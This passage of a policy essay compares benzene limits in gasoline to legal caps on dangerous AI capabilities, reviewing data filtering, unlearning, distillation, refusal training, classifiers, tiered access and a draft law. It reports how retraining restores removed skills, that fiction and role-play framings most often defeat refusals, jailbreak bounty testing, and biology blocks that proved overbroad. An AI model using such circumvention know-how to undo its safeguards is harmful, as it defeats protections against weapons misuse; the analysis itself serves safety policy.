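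Those percentages correspond to slowdowns of 1.7 and 1.2, far below 7,000. Roland and colleagues removed different subjects and compared each model with earlier points in a single training run rather than with smaller models. A legal limit based on slowdown would have to specify such details.

Modules would also let a developer use one training run to produce both a version of a model for vetted laboratories and a version for everyone else. Before an open-weight release, the developer could delete the module that holds the dangerous capability.

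### How much training puts the subject back

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't train a model in how to behave when that subject comes up. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added such training. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. General performance hardly changed, though performance on biology fell somewhat.

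Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to perform as well as an unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues made a similar count for biology. The last column of the table gives these token counts as a share of the model's original training.

| Study | Parameters | Method | Tokens to restore the subject | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
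| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Strict document filtering | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Localization | 92 million | 2.5% |

Suppression made the subject about 20 times as hard to restore as document filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is still very little text.

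Restoring a subject after document filtering took about 900 times as many tokens in one study as in the other, even though the model in the first was smaller. The subjects and training text differed, but the retraining procedure probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi chose the settings that restored each model with the fewest tokens, as a competent attacker would. A regulator who wanted to require a minimum amount of retraining to restore a capability would need to specify the procedure and keep updating it as people found faster ones.

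### What developers filter

By 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said that they filtered harmful content from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

A general statement about filtering training data may not refer to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and personal data from the model's training text, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. An outsider would therefore have to test a model, rather than rely on such statements, to find out whether it lacks a dangerous capability.

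Developers have reasons to be cautious about filtering training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties with large-scale filtering. Filtering added little computing cost in *Deep Ignorance*, but a company would also have to define and label each hazard, and it might discover a mistake only after an expensive training run.

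### Biological models trained without virus data

Some developers have already left a hazardous subject out of the training data for specialized biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded many viral proteins. Both models were released with open weights.

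*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training restored some of Evo 2's missing ability. The training worked well for viruses closely related to those in the new data and less well for more distant ones. The model already contained some relevant information before this training.

Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to say how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects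 of mutations in viral proteins, but nearly as much for other proteins.

Further training on the excluded data then restored almost all of the lost performance at low cost. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the argument that hazardous data is hard to collect mostly doesn't apply here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their tests measured general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

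### What forms from other material

Data filtering resembles rerouting in a refinery because both act before the hazard forms, and neither stops it from forming from other material. After rerouting, the reformer still makes some benzene from heavier aromatics, and Anchorage's engines probably also made benzene from the aromatics left in their fuel.

Similarly, when Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model further on laboratory data about nonviral proteins only, it recovered part of its lost skill with viral ones, though it remained worse than an unfiltered model with the same extra training. When the researchers excluded only some families of viruses, the loss of skill was mostly limited to those families, which suggests that the models could not learn much about one family from the others.

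Nobody can yet predict to what extent large language models will develop unsafe capabilities from harmless data that passes a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether this can happen in practice as an open question. Chemists, by contrast, know which molecules turn into benzene in a reformer, and the EPA could estimate in advance how much benzene would still form after refiners rerouted those molecules.

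The effect of scale is uncertain too. In the experiments on medicine, viral proteins and removable modules, filtering worked better as models grew, but the largest model had only 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few included in the prompt.

Filtering also works much better for some hazards than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in that text. Filtering therefore looks more promising for known biological and chemical weapons than for computer attacks, which draw heavily on ordinary programming skill. Roland and colleagues did remove a cybersecurity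 module, but it held what their model had learned from cybersecurity research papers, and they tested how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

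## Removing or blocking a capability after training

Even if developers filter the training text, a model may work out a dangerous skill from harmless material, or a customer may add one later by fine-tuning. Developers can try to deal with both problems after training, much as a refinery can saturate the benzene in reformate regardless of which molecules it came from.

After training a model, developers can either remove a dangerous capability or leave it in place and control what users get out of it. Unlearning is an attempt at removal. Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on control.

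### How unlearning works

Research on unlearning grew out of privacy law, and most early methods tried to erase particular facts or records. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to erase whole subjects. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and researchers later used the same family of tests to study data filtering. They also published representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method for lowering a model's score on the questions.

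Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce activations for hazardous text that the later layers can't use, while keeping its activations for other text as they were. It adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous text

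retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of harmless text

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀(*t*) is the list at the same layer of the original model. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and *α* sets how much weight preserving everything else gets.

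Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the target *c***u** was (6, 8). If a hazardous token has activations of (1, 2), its forget loss is 5² + 6², or 61. Moving the activations to (5, 7) reduces the loss to 2. If a harmless token moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1), its retain loss rises from 0 to 1, which adds 100 to the total if *α* is 100. Training therefore favors changes that affect hazardous text and leave harmless text alone. (Real models have thousands of activations per token, and these values are invented.)

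Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents about computer attacks as the hazardous text, and general Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. The documents about attacks came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They changed the parameters of only three layers, so the method takes little computation even for large models. They didn't try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the rest of the model.

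The table shows their results on three open-weight models of the time. Guessing would score 25 percent. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

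RMU, an unlearning method, removed nearly nine tenths of Yi-34B's advantage over guessing on hazardous biology questions and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by two points. Earlier methods did far worse. One of them lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score to 40.7 percent and still left its hazardous biology score at 50.2 percent.

Despite the small drop in MMLU, Li and colleagues found that the models lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, though they kept their knowledge of college biology and computer science. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a fall of 25 points in two of them would lower the average by less than one point. Later studies, such as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), also use MMLU to check for side effects. A regulator who wanted to know what else unlearning had removed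 would need to test related subjects separately.

The choice of harmless text probably explains part of the damage, since general Wikipedia articles do little to preserve a model's knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and security texts, but RMU worked better without them because training on related material tended to bring back what the model was supposed to forget.

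### Whether the knowledge is gone

Besides measuring test scores, Li and colleagues checked the unlearned model in two ways. They trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, the search covered only one question on each subject, and Li and colleagues suspected that changing three layers might obscure the knowledge more than remove it.

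Later work largely supports that suspicion. Unlearning can lower a test score more than data filtering does, but in the filtering studies, retraining restored the capability much sooner after unlearning than after filtering.

A model can score low on the test without any change to its parameters, so a low score doesn't prove that the capability has been removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers the activations away from a hazardous subject while the model is running. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the score in hazardous computer security from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, slightly below RMU's score, and lowered MMLU by less than a point. Anyone who ran the same parameters without the steering would have the original model.

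*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers stronger evidence that capabilities survive attempts to remove them, and a possible remedy. Some models in the study were trained to imitate an "oracle", a model that had never learned the unwanted skill. Even those that imitated it well kept the skill in a latent form that a determined user could bring out.

The remedy is distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. A developer first makes the old model unlearn the skill, then trains the new model on its outputs. If the old model never shows the skill, the new one has nothing to learn it from. The study found that distillation discarded the latent skill while keeping the behavior the developer wanted.

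This works for much the same reason as data filtering, since the fresh network is never trained on the hazardous material. Developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so some of them could add an unlearning step to that process. But a developer who wants to keep the full-size model would have to pay for a second large training run. The method also requires that the teacher's outputs reveal nothing of the skill and that the student not acquire it from everything else it learns. Whether the second condition holds is also an open question for filtering.

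### An attempt to lower one skill in a commercial model

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's skill at computer attacks. A week earlier, it had decided to keep its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at such attacks. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic didn't explain how it tried to reduce this skill or whether the efforts worked.

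*Opus 4.7 Part 1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the scores in the model's system card. Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of the security puzzles in the Cybench test, the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, it scored 73 percent, compared with 74 for Opus 4.6 and 83 for Mythos Preview. It produced a fully working attack on the Firefox browser in 1.2 percent of attempts, compared with 0.8 percent for Opus 4.6 and 72 percent for Mythos Preview. But it made partial progress in 45.2 percent of attempts, about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

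Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and skill at cyberattacks usually rises with programming skill. The flat scores could therefore mean that the experiment held back an increase. But they are weak evidence, because Opus 4.6 had already nearly reached the top of Cybench, and the Firefox results point the other way. Measuring the effect would require Anthropic to publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment.

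It is just as unclear whether the cyber experiment weakened the model's other abilities. Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 percent on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, down from 83.7 percent for Opus 4.6. But no evidence links this drop to the experiment, and new models often score lower than their predecessors on some tests.

Whatever Anthropic achieved with Opus 4.7, its later models were soon more capable at cyber tasks. According to Anthropic, the next model in the series, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when its safeguards were off. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, all without safeguards.

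| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working attack | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete attacks | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

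Leaving security tasks out of the deliberate training wasn't enough to keep the skill low. Similarly, a refiner who runs the reformer harder to raise octane also gets more benzene. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the cyber skill of Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

Some evidence suggests that a model can be good at finding flaws without being as good at exploiting them. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at turning them into attacks, which is roughly the combination a defender would want. But Anthropic doesn't claim to have designed it that way, and the gap narrowed in a more realistic test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested an early version of Opus 5 on attacking simulated computer networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. In one simulation of a company's network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight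 of ten attempts.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training uses the same methods as the rest of a model's later training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with good refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests, until it declines similar ones. This changes the model's parameters but is not meant to remove knowledge.

Anthropic tests refusals in seven languages with two sets of requests, one harmful and the other on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer. When used through Anthropic's programming interface, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.3 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.09 percent of the others. In the company's consumer app, which gives the model additional safety instructions, the figures rose to 98.5 and 0.47 percent. Opus 5 was most likely to fail when a user presented a harmful request as fiction, role-play or a mockup.

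Wrongful refusals had been falling. Mowshowitz notes that on Anthropic's test at the time, Opus 4.6 refused 0.71 percent of harmless requests and Opus 4.7 refused 0.28 percent (0.05 percent in English).

Even a low error rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a million people ask about sensitive subjects and 1,000 of them (an invented number) mean harm. At the rates for the consumer app, the model would give a harmless response to about 985 of the harmful requests and refuse about 4,700 harmless ones, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable if it prevents a serious attack.

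### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate AI system that monitors the conversation and can stop the main model from answering. It doesn't depend on the main model's judgment, so a user who talks the model into helping still has to get past the classifier.

Screening every conversation with a large classifier would take a lot of computing power, so Anthropic screens for cyberattacks in two stages, much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered training text. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's activations, checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model trained to recognize attacks, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful conversations, then added attacks generated by its own automated testers.

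The developer also has to decide what to block. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic sorted cyber requests for Opus 4.7 into three groups. It blocked requests that almost never have a harmless purpose and dual-use requests that could do serious damage, and it allowed dual-use requests with less potential for harm. Its finer rules for Opus 5 let anyone ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because people who have the source code are more often defenders. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software is sold, because attackers are more likely to need such searches.

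Whether a user submits source code or a compiled program is only probabilistic evidence of their intent. An attacker can download the source code of any open-source program, and a security researcher may have good reason to examine a compiled one. But this distinction lets the developer separate uses of a skill that nobody knows how to separate inside the model.

### One model under two names

The clearest case of control around a model is a pair Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and was at first available only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies.

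When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing attack code, but Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers flagged the test requests.

These safeguards held up fairly well in the tests Anthropic describes. Outsiders offered rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes the safeguards useless for almost any request, and didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic thinks such techniques probably can't be prevented completely, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before they spread. It also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to detect attacks split across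 many requests.

It is hard to tell how many requests the classifiers block by mistake. Anthropic said at launch that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure includes sessions where they were right to block. The refusal rates of under 1 percent don't measure these mistakes either, because Anthropic recorded them with the classifiers off. The company admitted that its safeguards in biology and chemistry were too broad, and it sent most requests on those subjects to Opus 4.8. When it lifted most of its biology blocks that August, it in effect conceded that they had been unnecessary.

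Anthropic tried a less visible method for the third dangerous capability, automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's statement that Fable 5 would become less effective at developing advanced language models when certain safeguards were active. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and users would not have known when it was happening. The company soon reversed the decision and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. Hidden limits are a problem for outside testers as well as customers, because a tester who didn't know about them could wrongly conclude that the model lacked a skill.

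A company that runs its own model can also withdraw it. On June 12, days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export control order. By late July, Fable 5 was again the most capable Claude model available to the public.

### Fuller access for verified users

Blocking dual-use requests takes help away from the people who need it most. In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested giving the public a model with dangerous knowledge removed by unlearning, and giving approved researchers the original. Anthropic and OpenAI now divide access in a similar way, mostly without unlearning.

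The same model can have different limits for different users. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which removes blocks on work such as finding and confirming security flaws. Companies can also apply for permission to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to test its security. Anthropic planned a separate program for biology, in which selected researchers would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards.

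OpenAI launched its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and later expanded it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals and organizations can apply, and OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organization, security expertise and planned defensive work. Approved customers may not resell the access or build it into products for others, and approval doesn't authorize them to test systems they don't own or have permission to test. OpenAI also wants them to keep the approved workspace separate from any that serves their own customers.

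If someone uses a customer's approved login in violation of the terms, the contract requires the customer to cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, without the usual cap on what a customer can owe. Government agencies can apply for a version limited to authorized defensive work. These terms give customers a strong reason to guard their access, though they would hardly deter a spy who had stolen a login.

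Botcrawl, a security news site, reported that users at the highest access levels could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the then-current GPT-5.4 that refuses security work less often and has some added defensive abilities. OpenAI changed the model as well as the controls around it, but it did so to let verified users do more, not to remove capabilities from the public version.

Canada's exemptions from its benzene limit work similarly, but an AI company can more easily check how customers use its product because it can see every request.

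### Which methods limit content

A refinery that saturates or extracts benzene removes it before selling the gasoline, and the benzene stays out no matter who buys the fuel. The table applies that standard to the AI methods.

| Method | Is the skill still in the model? | What happens if someone downloads the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Often, in suppressed form | The change goes with it, but retraining can undo it |
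| Unlearning, then distillation | Apparently not, in early research | The removal goes with it |
| Refusal training | Yes | The refusals go with it, but retraining can undo them |
| Classifiers | Yes | They stay behind |
| Verified access | Yes | It no longer applies |

Only distillation after unlearning comes close to what saturation or extraction does to benzene, and no developer discussed here reports using it to remove a dangerous capability from a commercial model. Ordinary unlearning appears to remove a capability when the model is tested, but the capability often remains. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models, whose users can't access the parameters.

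A classifier is more like a catalytic converter, which cleans up a car's exhaust without changing the fuel. The EPA's 2007 rule used vehicle controls alongside the benzene limit, and fuel regulators don't treat such controls as second best. A classifier has one advantage over a device on a car, because the developer runs it, can improve it for every user at once, and doesn't have to rely on the owner to leave it in place. But it protects only the copy of the model that the developer runs. A thief who stole the model's parameters would get Mythos-level skill with no classifier attached, and Anthropic counts security against such theft among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

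Among hosted models in commercial use, Fable 5 still comes closest to having a capability limit. The product stays on sale, and as long as the classifiers work, it is no better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers flagged requests. But if Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in that role, Fable's users would get much more help with attacks unless the company also blocked those requests on Opus 5.

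Distillation might in principle keep such a ceiling in place when a model is released for download. A developer could train a new network on Fable 5's public outputs, including the weaker answers to flagged requests, and release that network instead. This could work for specialist knowledge of pathogens, which the new network would rarely see. It looks much less promising for cyberattacks, because the new network would also learn from the ordinary code Fable writes, and Opus 5 became good at attacks without being deliberately trained for them.

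## What a legal limit on AI capabilities would have to say

Anthropic chose to hold Fable 5's skill at cyberattacks down to that of an older model. No law requires this limit, so the company can raise it at any time. The AI laws that American states and the European Union have passed require developers to test their most advanced models, publish the results and manage the risks, but none caps a capability at a stated level.

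### What present rules require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all deal with the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which supported all three, classes them as transparency laws in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Anthropic's summary of its own proposals, which has the same title, California and New York already require developers to test their models and to publish system cards, a summary of the test results, and a framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks.

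SB 53 requires slightly more than disclosure. The largest developers must include capability thresholds in their frameworks, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But the company writes the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons. A benzene rule written this way would let each refiner choose its own limit.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not state how much capability is too much. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer to doing so. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Again the company makes the judgment first, although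 the EU's AI Office can challenge it. The code's commitments are also meant to be interpreted by their purpose because AI changes so quickly, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out, whereas a benzene limit of 0.62 vol% needs no such guidance.

American federal policy is looser. Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September 2026, the leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

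The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would require audits of four leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats opposed it within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

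Developers' own frameworks mostly set conditions on models that reach a capability threshold. When one of Anthropic's models reaches a threshold such as CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, the company adds safeguards and may still sell the model. In November 2026 it went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei calls the company's recent steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

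| Rule | Legal force | What it does about a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Mainly requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Requires testing and safeguards |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Requires safeguards, and no release if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Relies on developers to police themselves |
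| Great American AI Act | Draft | Would require audits |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Company policy | Require safeguards once the capability appears |

### A draft in seven clauses

If a legislature wanted to cap an AI capability the way the EPA capped benzene, the best candidate would probably be help with known biological weapons, because it depends more on specialist knowledge than the other capabilities do. The following text and its numbers are invented.

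1. A developer may not supply a model that gives people with basic technical training more than the permitted help in making a listed biological agent.
2. A licensed laboratory measures this help before release, using harmless stand-in tasks. It tests a hosted model with the safeguards that users will face. It tests an open-weight model after removing the refusals and trying to restore the skill.
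3. People with the model may succeed at the tasks at most 1.5 times as often as people with only a search engine. The developer has to show this with 95 percent confidence.
4. The developer may comply by any method.
5. The rule applies to hosted models released six months or more after its publication, and to open-weight models released a year or more after.
6. The regulator replaces the tasks every six months and reviews the ceiling every year.
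7. The regulator can stop the supply of a model at once, and can fine the developer a share of its worldwide revenue plus whatever it gained.

The most important choice is which capability to limit. Amodei's June plan calls for mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A ceiling is poorly suited to three of them. Limits on cybersecurity skill take tools away from defenders. Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Automated research happens mostly inside AI companies, so a ceiling on what they sell would hardly affect it.

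The draft applies to every developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests, as an example, rules for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI. That threshold would probably miss many specialized biological models, which can be small and cheap. To avoid the cost of human trials for harmless small models, the regulator could screen small models with a set of questions and order a trial only for those that score above a low mark.

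Testing would have to come before release, unlike in the benzene rule, where refiners test their own gasoline and determine their compliance after the year ends. That delay does little harm with benzene because a refiner can make up for exceeding the limit in one year. Amodei proposes that a government agency or government-licensed private organizations evaluate models, and that the government have the power to block or reverse a release.

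The ceiling of 1.5 is the weakest part of the draft, because nobody knows how much danger corresponds to that ratio. The EPA based its limit of 0.62 percent benzene on gasoline that refiners already made. A regulator could likewise set the ceiling at the ratio that the best-protected model on the market achieves, which would at least show that developers can meet it.

Proving compliance would also take a large trial. Suppose that a share *p* of people succeed with a search engine and that the model adds nothing. For a four-in-five chance of showing that the ratio is below 1.5, each group needs about

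*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2(1 − *p*)/*p* / (ln 1.5)²

people. If *p* is 30 percent, that comes to about 175, over twice as many as Hong and colleagues had in each group. Their pooled estimate of 1.4 had a range reaching 2.62, so the models from mid-2025 would have failed under this clause even though the trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome. That is the price of putting the burden of proof on the developer.

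Letting refiners choose their own method worked for benzene but failed for smog, where they removed whatever was cheapest to remove. AI developers would be similarly tempted to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that costs less than removing the dangerous capability. Clause 2 addresses this by requiring tests of what each kind of user could get the model to do. A classifier that blocks dangerous outputs would therefore count towards compliance for a hosted model, but not for an open-weight model, which users can run without the classifier.

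The EPA gave refiners nearly four years to build equipment. Anthropic released or announced at least four generations of its Mythos models between April and November 2026, so a four-year delay would exempt most of the models a legislature meant to cover. Developers still need some lead time. They can add a classifier to a finished model, but they have to filter data before pretraining, so the draft gives open-weight developers longer.

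The law would have to allow the limit to be loosened as well as tightened. The benzene limit of 0.62 percent has stood since 2011, but Anthropic dropped most of its biology blocks within a few months. The regulator should keep the ceiling separate from the test tasks, which will need updating because developers will learn to pass old ones. An update that makes the tests easier to pass would raise the ceiling without anyone having decided to.

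Fuel law's fines are too small to copy for AI. A fine of $25,000 a day comes to about $9 million a year, under 1 percent of what a company would have to spend to be covered in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. Fuel law also adds the violator's gain from the violation to the fine. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic has proposed fines tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

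Fines do not compensate anyone, so a legislature would also have to decide whether a developer that passes the test can still be sued. Amodei thinks people should be able to sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. One reason may be that a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

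### Whether "greatest reduction achievable" could replace the number

The Clean Air Act told the EPA to find the greatest reduction achievable considering cost, and the agency used that instruction to set a numerical limit. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same instruction without requiring a numerical limit. The legislature would not need to know how much harm each level of capability causes, and developers would have to do more as methods improved. The data filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, so a regulator could make a good case for requiring something like it now.

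A legal limit could still leave a large risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who minimizes the chance of an AI catastrophe within a fixed budget for lost customer service and a deadline that limits how long any advance may be delayed. This is close to the Clean Air Act's test. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with development at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. No other rule that Gan tested within the budget lowered the chance by more than about one additional percentage point.

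The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the results depend on Gan's calibration. But in the model, a company could do everything affordable, comply fully, and still leave an even chance of disaster. A refiner who does everything affordable leaves half a percent of benzene in gasoline, but that adds only a small risk for each driver.

An AI regulator would also have trouble finding out what is achievable. For benzene, the EPA modeled individual refineries, based on processes that engineers had run for years. The most promising ways to remove a capability from an AI model are still mostly at the research stage, and the developers who know most about the cost have a reason to exaggerate it.

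A law could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed ceiling that applies regardless of cost and requiring each developer to make any further reduction it can reasonably afford. The benzene rule has roughly this structure, with a firm maximum of 1.3 vol% and a stricter average. A developer that could not get under the AI ceiling would have to withhold the model, so the law could not offer the hardship extensions that some refiners got.

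### Why two models can't average out

Suppose two refineries each make 500 million gallons of gasoline a year, one with 0.40 vol% benzene and the other with 0.84 vol%. Together they put 2.0 + 4.2 = 6.2 million gallons of benzene into the fuel supply, the same total as if both were at their average of 0.62 vol%. If risk rises linearly with exposure and about as many people breathe the fumes from each refinery's gasoline, the expected number of leukemia cases depends on the total.

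Capabilities don't add up in this way. Suppose that the ceiling is a score of 30 on some test of weapons knowledge, and that two models score 10 and 50. They also average 30, but someone planning an attack will use the model that scores 50. For gasoline and for deliberate misuse, the quantities that matter are roughly

benzene: *V*₁*b*₁ + *V*₂*b*₂ + …

misuse: the largest of *c*₁, *c*₂, …

where *V* is a refinery's volume, *b* its benzene content, and *c* a model's capability. If an attack becomes feasible at a score of 40, two models at 30 don't enable it, and the pair at 10 and 50 does.

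Averaging would also be easy to exploit. A developer with a model at 50 could release nine trivial models at 10 and bring its average down to 14. Weighting each model by its number of users would not help, because a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Averaging over time has the same problem. A refinery can make up for a bad week by producing cleaner gasoline later in the year, but if an AI developer's safeguards fail for a week, an attacker may already have gotten the help they needed. If a developer openly releases the weights of a dangerous model, it can't recall them. For the same reason, it would make no sense to let developers save credits or carry deficits into the next year.

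Even a separate ceiling for each model may miss some risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Testers should therefore let participants use other publicly available models alongside the new one, and count it against the new model if the combination exceeds the ceiling. This would be hard on a developer whose model is harmless by itself, but the regulator can still stop the new release and may be unable to withdraw the old one.

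Averages make sense for AI harms that are small, frequent and independent, such as mistaken refusals or minor errors by agents, because the total harm depends on how many there are, as it does with benzene.

For catastrophic capabilities, these parts of the fuel rule carry over to different degrees:

| Part of the benzene rule | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Naming one constituent | Yes, if the law also specifies the user and the task |
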